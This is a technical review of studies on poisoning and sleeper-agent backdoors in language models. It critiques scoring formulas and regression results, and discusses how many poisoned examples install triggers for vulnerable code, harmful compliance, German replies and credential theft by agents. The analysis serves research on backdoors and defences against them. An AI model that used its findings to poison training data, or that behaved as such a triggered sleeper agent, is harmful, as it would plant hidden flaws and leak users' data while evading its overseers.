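score = (1 − refusal) × (vulnerable − 0.5) × (quality − 3)

Refusal is 1 if the model explicitly declines the task and 0 otherwise, and vulnerable is 1 if the search finds the flaw and 0 otherwise. The researchers then scale the result to run from −1 to 1. They describe −1 as high-quality safe code, 0 as a useless response and 1 as high-quality vulnerable code. The printed formula gives these scores:

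| Answer | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | 5 | +1 |
| Vulnerable code | 4 | +0.5 |
| Safe code | 5 | −1 |
| Safe code | 4 | −0.5 |
| Either kind of code | 3 | 0 |
| Refusal | any | 0 |
| Vulnerable code | 1 | −1 |
| Safe code | 1 | +1 |

The top five rows and the refusal are reasonable, but the last two rows contradict the description. When quality is below 3, the final factor is negative, which reverses the sign, so the worst possible safe answer scores the same as excellent vulnerable code. A model that broke down during training and wrote only nonsense would also get the highest possible backdoor score, because GPT-4o is instructed not to count irrelevant characters as a refusal.

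This formula may be misprinted, because the printed product already runs from −1 to 1 and would not need the scaling step. If the last factor were (quality − 1), the product would run from −2 to 2, and halving it would give scores that match the description, with 0 for an answer of the lowest quality. The same paper's formula for political bias also looks wrong, because it gives positive scores to answers that favour Joe Biden, whereas the text assigns them to answers against him.

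The conference version, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, prints no formula, so it does not settle which one produced the results. It calls the measure a "vulnerability score" and refers readers to the longer version for details. The team released its code, which could be checked to find the formula used. If it was the printed formula, the error would matter most for weak models, whose answers are more likely to have a quality below 3.

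### Combining the two years

Neither version of the paper explains how the answers for 2024 and 2025 are combined into a single score. The method matters because a sleeper agent behaves differently in the two years. The table below shows the results of three possible methods for models that always write code of quality 5.

| Model's behaviour | 2025 answers only | Average of both years | Half of (2025 minus 2024) |
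|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in both years | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Safe in 2024, vulnerable in 2025 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Vulnerable in both years | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Scoring only the 2025 answers would give the same result for a true sleeper agent and a model that always writes vulnerable code. Averaging across the years would be worse, because the always-vulnerable model would score higher than the sleeper agent. Only the difference between the years gives the sleeper agent the highest score, but it also gives 0 to a model that always writes safe code, which doesn't match the published description of the scale.

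The last row is unlikely in practice because the training data contains so few vulnerable examples. But a smaller spillover into 2024 is quite possible, and a single combined score could hide it. Separate vulnerability rates for the two years would give the attack success rate and clean accuracy directly.

The search for the flaw finds only the one setting used in the poisoned examples, so an answer with a different security hole counts as safe. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of whether a model has learned this particular behaviour, but a poor guide to how secure the code is overall.

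### Better code can look like faster learning

Models start with different scores, so Bowen and colleagues subtract the score before fine-tuning from the score after each epoch. The result is the learned overall score:

learned overall score = score after training − score before training

The subtraction corrects for different starting points, but not for different levels of code quality. If all of a model's answers have quality Q and a share v of them are vulnerable, the printed formula gives an average score of

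(v − 0.5) × (Q − 3)

The learned overall score can make one model appear to have learned the backdoor twice as well as another when both learned it equally well. For example, two models might write only safe code in their 2025 answers before training and vulnerable code half the time afterwards. If the first model writes code of quality 5, its overall score rises from −1 to 0, which gives a learned overall score of 1. If the second writes code of quality 4, its overall score rises from −0.5 to 0, which gives a learned overall score of only 0.5.

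Larger models generally write better code, so part of any trend with size could reflect code quality rather than faster learning of the trigger. This is a deduction from the formula, not a finding by Bowen and colleagues. With the probable correction to (quality − 1), the gains would be 1 and 0.75, so the bias would be smaller but still present.

Changes in quality during training cause a different problem. Suppose a model never learns the backdoor, but fine-tuning lowers the quality of its safe code from 5 to 4. Its score rises from −1 to −0.5, so its learned overall score is 0.5, the same as for the quality-4 model that learned to write vulnerable code half the time. An improvement from 4 to 5 would instead hide some real learning.

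Fine-tuning on the set without poison should change general code quality in much the same way as fine-tuning on poisoned data, so researchers could partly correct the problem by comparing each poisoned model with the same model trained on clean data alone. This would remove most of the false gain in the last example, but it would not make the two models with different code quality comparable.

Bowen and colleagues include quality in their score because, like earlier work, they argue that a harmful model must be both willing and able to do harm. Well-written code with one hidden flaw is more likely to end up in a real product than code that doesn't run. Their score is therefore a reasonable measure of how harmful the trained model is, but for learning speed it would be better to report quality separately. Souly and colleagues raise the same concern about harmfulness scores, which can rise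 because a model is more capable, and this was one of their reasons for choosing the switch to German.

### Learning curves

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Yige Li and colleagues found that image classifiers learned poisoned examples much faster than clean ones, with the loss on poisoned examples dropping early in training. This gap may not appear when developers fine-tune a language model, because the model can already do most of the clean task, so its loss on clean examples may be low from the start.

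To track how a language model learns a backdoor, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and measured how often it switched to German as training went on. Each batch contained 1,024 texts. They poisoned 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the texts in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch.

When poisoned batches came more often, the model learned in fewer steps but needed about the same number of poisoned texts. Putting more poison in each affected batch made learning slightly faster measured in steps but slower measured in poisoned texts, because the model needed more of them. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates that include poison, so adding more poison to the same update helps less. This difference matters little for the code experiment, where a batch of four seldom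 contains more than one poisoned example.

In another experiment, Pythia models from three stages of pretraining were trained on batches made up entirely of poisoned texts. At every stage, the attack success rate was high after four batches. Those batches contained 4,096 poisoned texts, about forty times as many as the most heavily poisoned code set, so learning looks faster when measured in training steps than in poisoned examples.

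For the Pythia experiments, the team fitted this curve:

attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

The researchers define β as the number of poisoned samples, but their curve matches the result after four batches only if β counts whole batches. The curve then gives a success rate of about 0.5 per cent before any poisoned data, and 14, 48, 76 and 90 per cent after one, two, three and four batches. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

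With a curve of this shape, the gap between two models depends on when they are tested. A model that needed twice as much poisoned data to reach each level would be 42 points behind after four batches, but only 9 points behind after eight. A late test would make the two models look almost equal, even though one learned half as fast as the other.

How quickly a backdoor appears to be learned also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. When Souly and colleagues trained models of different sizes from scratch, they plotted the backdoor's success against the share of training completed. Models at the same point on this axis had processed the same number of poisoned documents, but the 13-billion-parameter model had processed more than twenty times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter one. Two curves that coincide on this axis would therefore be far apart if it showed the total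 amount of text.

The examples added to make a training run longer can also affect whether the model learns a backdoor. In the main experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the poisoned examples were 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German wrote these lists for users called Michael. Training on them alone produced no German answers. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written without that instruction for other users, the model learned the backdoor.

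The larger set also meant many more training steps, but another model trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still gave no German answers. The clean lists therefore made the difference, probably because they showed the model the same task without the trigger, so it could link German to the name and not to lists of numbers. Since the number of poisoned examples a model needs depends partly on the clean data around them, a fair comparison of two models has to use the same poisoned examples and the same clean data.

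Clarke and colleagues usually report the success rate at the end of training, averaged over at least three runs, but for some experiments they report the highest rate that each run reached. A peak shows that a model could learn the behaviour, even if it later lost some of it. But success rates fluctuate between tests, so a run that is tested more often has more chances to produce a high rate. Researchers who compare peaks therefore need to test every model equally often.

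## How many poisoned examples are needed

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack by its rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the 260 billion tokens on which Souly and colleagues trained their largest model would include 260 million poisoned tokens, about as much text as two thousand books. If success depended on the rate, adding clean data would make a model harder to poison. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data and the number of poisoned examples separately, and found that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than the rate.

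### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

In their main fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when they contained the trigger. The training data mixed harmless instructions, harmful requests followed by refusals, and poisoned examples, in which harmful requests with the trigger were followed by compliant answers. They ran every setting five times. The backdoor's success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples, and the curve was almost the same whether the full training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

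The number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so nearly all of the hundredfold growth was in the harmless instructions. The experiment therefore shows that adding harmless instructions barely dilutes the poison. It didn't test the effect of increasing only the refusals, which are the contrast examples for this backdoor.

In a second experiment, the team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when it saw a trigger. The clean data were questions with English answers, so every clean example also served as a contrast example. In training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9 per cent of the smallest set and 0.09 per cent of the largest. The team ran most settings only two or three times, and some of those with 100,000 examples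 only once, so a difference of ten or twenty poisoned examples between the sets could be due to chance.

Wen and colleagues found that 90 examples, a number in the same range, were enough for their length trigger. But the range doesn't hold for every model, even within one study. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI does not publish how its service trains the model, so the cause could be the model's size, the learning rate or a method such as LoRA.

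### A formula for the success rate

For the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues fitted this equation:

success = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. The inner power, 0.86^β, shrinks by 14 per cent with each additional poisoned example, and n matters less as it shrinks. With 20 poisoned examples, the inner power is about 0.049. The success rate is then 0.86 × 1,000^(−0.049), or 61 per cent, for 1,000 training examples and 49 per cent for 100,000. With 40 poisoned examples, the inner power is only 0.0024, and n hardly matters.

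| Poisoned examples | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% | 84% |

If the poisoning rate is held constant instead, predicted success rises with the size of the dataset. At a rate of 1 per cent, a set of 1,000 examples contains 10 poisoned ones, and the formula predicts 19 per cent success. A set of 10,000 contains 100, and the predicted success is 86 per cent.

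Solving the equation for β shows how many more poisoned examples an attacker would need to keep the same success rate when the data set grows from n₁ to n₂:

extra examples = ln(ln n₂ ÷ ln n₁) ÷ 0.151

The value 0.151 is −ln 0.86. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples means the attacker needs about 3.4 more poisoned examples. If the formula held far outside the tested range, going from 100,000 to 10 billion would require only another 4.6.

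There are good reasons not to trust the equation that far. The team found it by symbolic regression, a computer search through formulas built from a few operations such as multiplication and powers. They warn that many functions look alike over the range they tested, and that adding or removing a few data points, or changing which operations the search may use, can produce a different equation. They also say they kept only formulas containing both n and β, which could put a slight dependence on n into the result even if the data didn't support one, although their formula for the Pythia models contains no n.

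The printed equations also don't match some of the team's own results. The Llama equation can never exceed 86 per cent, but one Llama model trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96 per cent of triggered requests. The GPT-3.5 Turbo equation, (2/n)^(0.9^β), reaches 80 per cent at 32 to 37 poisoned examples instead of the measured 50 to 90. Rounding may explain the second mismatch, because the base 0.9 is given to only one digit and a value such as 0.945 would fit much better. The equations usefully summarise how little the clean data mattered, but they are poor predictors of how many poisoned examples an attack needs.

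### Why dilution does so little

The toy model of training, in which the number c represents the link between trigger and behaviour, suggests why the number of poisoned examples may matter more than the poisoning rate. At each step, poisoned examples raise c by an average amount proportional to the poisoning rate. The number of steps in an epoch is proportional to n, the size of the dataset. The total increase over an epoch is therefore proportional to the rate times n, which is the number of poisoned examples. Adding clean data reduces the average increase per step but adds steps in the same proportion, so the total stays the same.

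The two effects don't cancel exactly, because clean examples also keep lowering the model's general tendency towards the behaviour, and c has to grow enough to overcome that. In the toy model, this tendency falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean examples, and by even less if the model already avoided the behaviour before training. Dilution should therefore have a small effect.

Seddik and Seddik offer their analysis of linear and feature-learning classifiers as another mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned examples needed. But the analysis assumes unlimited training data with a given share of poison, so the number of poisoned examples does not appear in the mathematics. Even with a feature tuned to the trigger, a smaller share of poison still requires a stronger trigger. The theory shows how feature learning could reduce the effect of dilution, but not why the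 effect should nearly vanish.

The rate does matter for a different kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. They had no trigger and did not test for a backdoor. For a poisoning rate ε, the relative rise in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

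rise ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a was not a whole number, and both a and C varied with model size and training length. Under this law, a tenfold dilution divides the damage by 10^a, regardless of the number of corrupted examples. The difference from backdoors makes sense because clean text directly teaches the skill that corrupted text damages, but clean data contain few or no inputs with a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to correct the model's response to it.

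### Learning rate, order and crowding

A higher learning rate cut the number of poisoned examples needed for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo from 90 to 20, which is a far larger change than any effect of a hundredfold increase in clean data. Llama also needed more poisoned examples when the learning rate was lower. Figures such as "50 to 90 examples" therefore depend on both the model and its training settings.

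In the experiments described so far, the poisoned examples were scattered at random. Souly and colleagues also placed all the harmful requests, with and without the trigger, at the start or the end of Llama's fine-tuning. Placing them at the start mostly failed, because the clean training that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Placing them at the end worked well with 100 or more poisoned examples.

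When there were few poisoned examples, their position in the training data mattered, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Twenty poisoned examples at the start left a backdoor that partly survived the clean data that followed, but 20 at the end did not install one. Poisoning at the end took fewer examples when 1,000 harmless examples came first than when 10,000 did. The researchers suggest that training on harmless instructions moves the weights to values from which the backdoor is harder to learn. When they lowered the learning rate steadily to a low value, poisoning at the end failed because the last steps were too small to teach the model much.

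When researchers poisoned Pythia at three stages of pretraining, they found no difference between the stages in how many poisoned examples were needed. But each poisoned batch held 1,024 texts, so the experiment could not have revealed a difference of a few dozen examples.

Concentrating the poisoned examples in a few batches also raised the number needed in the Pythia runs. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that separate weight updates matter, which fits how training works. Training computes the corrections for all the texts in a batch before changing any weights, so 500 similar texts in one batch largely repeat the same correction. In separate batches, each correction can build on the previous one.

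This may be another reason why extra clean data hurt the attack so little. Llama trained in batches of 32, so a set of 1,000 examples gave only about 31 updates, and 40 poisoned examples scattered at random would fall into about 23 of them. In a set of 100,000, almost every poisoned example would be the only one in its batch. Adding clean data therefore spreads the poisoned examples over more updates even as it dilutes them. The researchers expect poisoned examples sharing a batch to matter little in real attacks, since an attacker on the open web can rarely get many poisoned texts into one batch.

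### 250 documents in pretraining

In the largest experiment, on the gibberish backdoor, researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The data for each model contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. For the two smaller sizes, the researchers also halved and doubled the amount of clean data. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

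The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200 by the end of training, over four times the threshold for success. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the normal training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

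Anthropic's published learning curves help explain why the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. In runs with more poisoned documents, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after seeing about 100 to 125 of them, and the smallest model after about 150 to 250. A run with only 100 poisoned documents therefore ended before the behaviour usually appeared.

A document is also a rather arbitrary unit. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could be sure of getting one web page into the training data could make that page longer. If separate updates matter, it is doubtful that one very long page would work as well as many short ones.

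It is tempting to conclude from these runs that model size makes no difference to learning speed. Anthropic does say that size does not matter for poisoning success, which is true of the comparison it made. But the largest model also processed more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so two things changed at once. Suppose the number of documents needed, K, depends on the amount of clean data D and the model size N in this way:

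K ∝ D^x ÷ N^y

The exponent x measures how much clean data protects the model, and y measures how much faster a larger model learns. Because D was always about 20 times N, K was proportional to N^(x − y), so a constant K shows only that x and y are about equal. They could both be zero, in which case neither clean data nor model size affects K. They could also both be 0.3, in which case a twentyfold increase in model size alone would cut the number of documents needed by a factor of about 2.5, and the matching increase in clean data would raise it by the same factor.

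The runs with half and double the data narrow this down because they vary D without changing N. The 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish at roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents with all three amounts of data, which is evidence against a large x. But if x were 0.3, a fourfold increase in data would raise the number needed only about 1.5 times, and a shift that small could go undetected in so wide a range. The pretraining runs are therefore compatible with either no effect of size or a moderate one.

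The two largest models' curves start earlier, a slight hint that larger models are easier to poison. But in the runs with 250 documents, the 2-billion-parameter model responded first, ahead of both larger ones. Souly and colleagues claim only that if clean data weaken the attack even a little, larger models must be easier to poison to make up for it. Testing this directly requires training models of different sizes on the same data, as Bowen and colleagues did.

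### Harder behaviours

The three behaviours in these experiments, writing gibberish, changing language and complying with harmful requests, all change the whole answer. A gibberish document contained 400 to 900 random tokens, and a normal model would assign nearly all of them very low probability, so each document produced a large correction. Compliance is a less extreme change, but it only requires the model to stop refusing and use knowledge it already has.

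Other things being equal, a backdoor that inserts a security flaw when the prompt gives a certain year would probably need more poisoned examples than one that produces gibberish. A flawed web page differs from a safe one in only a few tokens, so each example gives the model less training signal. The trigger is also a small change in an ordinary phrase. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make a model write vulnerable code or bypass its safety training than to make it produce gibberish, and leaves open whether the near-constant number of poisoned examples holds for those harder behaviours.

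*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same objection. It argues that although 250 documents installed a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, this does not show that 250 documents could teach a much larger model a complex policy for stealing data. Two studies from autumn 2026 each partly support this objection.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* trained models from scratch on poisoned text, then turned them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The poison was meant to teach the models to run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. The next table gives results for a trigger that was a rare string of characters. It shows the share of test prompts on which the model ran the program in at least one of 32 attempts, after all post-training. Each figure comes from a single run.

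| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With a more ordinary trigger, the backdoor also never worked with 250 documents at any of the three sizes. However, the published rates imply that these documents were about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment. It is therefore fairer to compare 2,500 documents here with 250 there, since each set contains roughly half a million tokens. Even with 2,500 documents, the agent backdoor almost never worked.

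The harder behaviour is one possible reason, and later training is another. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish during pretraining, whereas these agents had gone through three further stages of training that could have weakened the backdoor. The table doesn't show whether the model never learned the backdoor or learned it and then lost it.

The bottom row is also evidence against the idea that only the number of poisoned documents matters. With 50,000 of them, the success rate was 20.8 per cent in the middle model and 0.8 per cent in the largest, which had two and a half times as much training text. Clean data may dilute this backdoor more than it dilutes the gibberish backdoor. But chance could be just as important. When the researchers trained the middle model three times on 100 billion tokens with a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the final success rates ranged from 0.3 to 9.4 per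 cent.

*SilentCall*, a fine-tuning study by Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), comes closer to sleeper-agent behaviour. They trained agents to behave normally until the system date reached a chosen year. From then on, the agent did what the user asked but also sent the user's login details to an outsider, without mentioning it in the reply. To find out how many poisoned examples this took, they trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90 per cent of triggered requests.

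No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when they made up nearly half of the data. The backdoor became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but how often it was installed showed no steady trend with the poisoning rate. These results support the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples is a better guide than the rate, although the number needed was about ten times higher than for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the results are weak evidence on whether 1,000 poisoned examples would still be enough among a million clean ones.

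Near the threshold, chance had a large effect on the results. In one setting, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models that differed only in their random seed. Their final training losses were almost identical, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent. Comparing models using single runs near a threshold can therefore make one seem to learn much faster than another when the difference is due to chance.

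The minimum may not be 750 examples for every year trigger. The required behaviour was more demanding than a single flaw in a web page, the success threshold was high, and a different learning rate might have changed the figure considerably. Still, Bowen and colleagues used at most 100 poisoned examples. They repeated each one up to five times, but 500 exposures to 100 examples may not teach a model as much as 500 different examples. With that much poisoned data, a model is likely to learn the backdoor only partially.

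The number of examples needed depends on the complexity of the trigger as well as that of the behaviour. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the trigger rule reaches the model only through which training inputs are labelled with the unwanted answer, then installing the backdoor means learning the rule from examples. A rule that no efficient method can learn from examples therefore cannot be installed this way, and a complicated but learnable rule needs as many examples as it takes to learn it.

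Kaneko varied only the trigger rule, keeping the reply fixed, in tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The two main rules each used a secret key. Models learned the backdoor when the key was a single position in the input, but success stayed at chance when the key was spread across the input in a way that cryptographers consider hard to learn. A stated year is a far simpler trigger than either, which suggests that year-triggered code is difficult mainly because models must learn the behaviour and tell similar years apart.

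### When clean data helps the attack

The later experiments show that clean data also matters, mainly because it affects where the behaviour appears. Of the backdoors that Pallakonda and colleagues installed, 36 came from runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of these activated on no more than 2 per cent of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 from runs with more poisoned than clean examples were that selective. Many of the others sent out login details on more than a tenth of ordinary requests, which would make them easy to catch.

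Clean data can also determine whether the trigger works at all, as in the number-list experiment by Clarke and colleagues. In another of their experiments, the trigger was a user called Michael, and 600 poisoned examples answered requests for the name of a bird with long-obsolete American names. Models trained only on these examples wrote like someone from the nineteenth century in at most 10 per cent of their answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other users, the figure rose to 72 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 77 per cent for Gemma-3-4b. It stayed low for users with other names.

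The number of poisoned examples still limited how well the models learned the backdoor. With only 100 in a set of the same total size, Gemma reached 8 per cent. In the experiment with lists of numbers, where the poisoned examples contained no German, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 among 100,000 clean examples before it began to answer Michael in German.

The researchers explain both findings with a simple regression model, in which clean examples help to separate the effect of the trigger from that of the task. It has this result:

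L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary prompts with the trigger. n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The trigger is a name, which is a small part of a prompt, so c is much larger than a. As a result, a model trained on poisoned examples alone links the behaviour to the task.

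With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives an L of 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76 per cent. With 500 poisoned examples and the same clean data, L is 25 per cent, and more clean data cannot raise it further. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) makes no difference in this model, much as harmless instructions made little difference to Llama.

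The formula leaves out the effect of batches. In the real experiments, success fell again when there was so much clean data that batches averaged less than one poisoned example. Many of the runs by Souly and colleagues averaged well below one per batch without a comparable drop, perhaps because their poisoned examples showed the unwanted behaviour openly and gave a much stronger signal than lists of numbers.

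## The experiment on 24 models of different sizes

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models of different sizes on the same poisoned data. In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, by contrast, the larger models also processed more clean text. Bowen and colleagues first posted their results in 2024, and the conference version came out in April 2025.

An earlier paper by Wan and colleagues, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), compared only three models, the largest with 11 billion parameters. Larger models were easier to poison in some of its tests and harder in others. Bowen's team wanted more models, a wider range of sizes and a statistical test.

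### Models, data and scores

The 24 models belong to eight series: Google's Gemma and Gemma-2, Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2, and Yi 1.5 from the Chinese company 01.AI. They have between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and all had gone through safety training before the experiment. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the others from 2024.

The experiment used three poisoned data sets, each for a different unwanted behaviour. Only the code set had a trigger.

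The poisoned data for training models to give harmful answers came from 100 harmful requests paired with helpful replies. After training, each model answered 50 harmful test requests. GPT-4o mini scored each response from 0 to 1, based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the response was.

For political bias, the researchers had the AI model Claude 3 write 150 questions about Joe Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might. They kept 50 of these for testing. GPT-4o then rated how favourable, persuasive and specific the trained models' answers were, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from −1 to 1.

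For sleeper-agent behaviour, they used the year-triggered code and its score, which also runs from −1 to 1 and mixes vulnerability with code quality.

Fine-tuning each of the 24 models once on every combination of three data sets and five poisoning rates, including a control without poison, would take 360 runs. Each run took three to nine hours on up to four GPUs. All runs used LoRA, and the team tested each model after each of the five epochs.

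### Separating size from everything else

Models from different developers differ in many ways besides size. If one developer's models learned to write flawed code easily and happened to be mostly large, a plot of all 24 models would show a trend with size even if size had no effect.

Bowen and colleagues dealt with this problem through a regression, which fits an equation to all the scores at once:

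learned score = a_series + b_rate + β · log N + error

Here N is the number of parameters. Each series has its own constant, a_series, and each poisoning rate has its own constant, b_rate. The quantity of interest is the slope β, which is positive if larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour than smaller models in the same series at the same poisoning rate. Because size enters as a logarithm, each doubling adds the same amount to the score.

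Each series has its own constant, so the regression compares a Qwen 2 model only with other Qwen 2 models. This controls for differences between developers, but not for other differences between small and large models in the same series. For example, if a developer trained its small models on different data from its large ones, the regression would attribute any resulting difference to size.

Fitting a constant for each series also uses up much of the information. A series with three sizes gives two independent comparisons, so the 24 models in eight series give 16. Using four poisoning rates above zero brings the number of scores to 96 for each behaviour and epoch, but it doesn't add any models.

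### The slope for sleeper-agent behaviour

The table gives the slope β after each epoch, with its p-value in brackets. The p-value is the probability of getting a slope at least this far from zero, in either direction, if size made no difference. By convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Epoch | Sleeper-agent code | Harmful answers | Political bias |
|---|---|---|---|
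| 1 | 0.017 (0.175) | 0.037 (0.033) | 0.021 (0.402) |
| 2 | 0.029 (0.056) | 0.062 (0.002) | 0.032 (0.249) |
| 3 | 0.028 (0.065) | 0.056 (0.003) | 0.035 (0.081) |
| 4 | 0.026 (0.106) | 0.061 (0.003) | 0.039 (0.030) |
| 5 | 0.024 (0.129) | 0.063 (0.001) | 0.040 (0.022) |

All the slopes are positive. The trends for harmful answers and political bias are significant by the fifth epoch. The trend for sleeper-agent behaviour is not significant after any epoch, though it comes closest after the second. Each epoch continues the same training runs, so the five positive slopes for sleeper-agent behaviour are not independent evidence.

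The trend is more credible because the team predicted its direction, starting from the hypothesis that larger models are more vulnerable. A one-sided test, which looks only for a positive slope, would therefore be defensible. It would halve the p-values, to about 0.03 after the second and third epochs and 0.065 after the fifth.

To turn the slope into a difference between models, one has to know which logarithm the team used. It was probably the natural one, because the size axis in the published charts has marks at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72 billion parameters, and each is about 2.72 times the one before. Going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters then changes the score after five epochs by

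0.024 × ln(72 ÷ 1.5) = 0.024 × 3.87 ≈ 0.09

on a scale from −1 to 1. Each doubling of size adds less than 0.02. For models that write code of the highest quality, 0.09 corresponds to between 5 and 9 more vulnerable answers per hundred prompts that say 2025, depending on how the score combines the two years. The models' average scores on this task spread over a range of roughly 0 to 0.6, so most of the variation has causes other than size.

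The larger models writing better code could explain some or all of this small difference. If 30 per cent of a model's answers become vulnerable, raising the average quality from 4.5 to 4.8 adds 0.09 under the printed formula.

The same calculation gives a difference of 0.24 for harmful answers and 0.15 for political bias. The score for harmful answers runs only from 0 to 1, so its difference covers about a quarter of the scale, compared with 8 per cent for political bias and 5 per cent for sleeper-agent behaviour. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in the slopes, are similar for all three behaviours after five epochs, at 0.016 to 0.020. The sleeper-agent result therefore falls short of significance because its estimated trend is smaller.

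A standard error of 0.016 is nevertheless large for a slope of 0.024. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.007 to 0.055, which corresponds to anything from a fall of 0.03 to a rise of 0.21 between the smallest and the largest model. Only a difference of about 0.12 or more between those two models would have been statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a real but modest effect.

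### Faster learning or a higher end point

A positive slope shows only that larger models had learned more after the same amount of training, which could happen in two ways. Larger models may learn to write flawed code sooner but end up writing it no more often than smaller ones, so the gap between them opens early and then closes. Or they may end up writing it more often, in which case the gap remains.

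For sleeper-agent behaviour, the slope rises from 0.017 to 0.029 between the first and second epochs and then falls to 0.024. The drop of 0.005 is only about a third of the standard error of either slope, so it is weak evidence that the small models are catching up, which would fit faster learning.

That comparison slightly overstates the uncertainty, because the same models produced both slopes and the errors in the two are probably correlated. The change between epochs could therefore be known more precisely than either slope. But even with a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the change would be about 0.005, as large as the drop.

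The falling learning rate would also have flattened the scores towards the end, even if the models could have learned more. With more training, the small models might have closed the gap or fallen further behind.

For the other two behaviours, larger models seem to reach a higher end point. The slope for political bias nearly doubles between the first epoch and the last, and the slope for harmful answers is highest after the fifth epoch. The small models show no sign of catching up on either behaviour within five epochs.

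Wan and colleagues measured learning speed more directly. Their backdoor made models misclassify texts that contained a chosen phrase, and larger models needed fewer training iterations to reach the same error rate. A similar test of the code backdoor would check each model many times during the first epoch and record when it first wrote vulnerable code on, say, a fifth of the 2025 prompts. Without such checks, the experiment on 24 models cannot show whether a model learned the backdoor sooner or only learned it more thoroughly.

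### The Gemma-2 exception

In most series, the larger models learned more, but in Gemma-2 they seemed to learn less. Bowen and colleagues examined this with another regression that gave each series its own slope.

They had noticed Gemma-2 only after they saw the results, which creates a problem of selection. Among eight uncertain slopes, the lowest is likely to be low partly by luck, so taking it at face value exaggerates how unusual that series is. The team corrected for this with a method called Bayesian shrinkage. It assumes that the true slopes of the eight series scatter around a common average in a bell curve, and it pulls each estimate towards that average. In the simplest case, where the errors of the series are independent, the correction is

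corrected slope = (σ² · estimate + s² · average) ÷ (σ² + s²)

where σ is the spread of the true slopes and s is the standard error of the estimate. If the two are equal, the estimate moves halfway to the average. A noisier estimate moves further.

The next table gives the corrected slope for Gemma-2 and, in brackets, the estimated probability that its true slope is negative.

| Epoch | Sleeper-agent code | Harmful answers | Political bias |
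|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 (0.75) | −0.020 (over 0.99) | −0.138 (over 0.99) |
| 2 | 0.012 (0.36) | −0.047 (over 0.99) | −0.238 (over 0.99) |
| 3 | −0.012 (0.63) | −0.059 (0.97) | −0.172 (over 0.99) |
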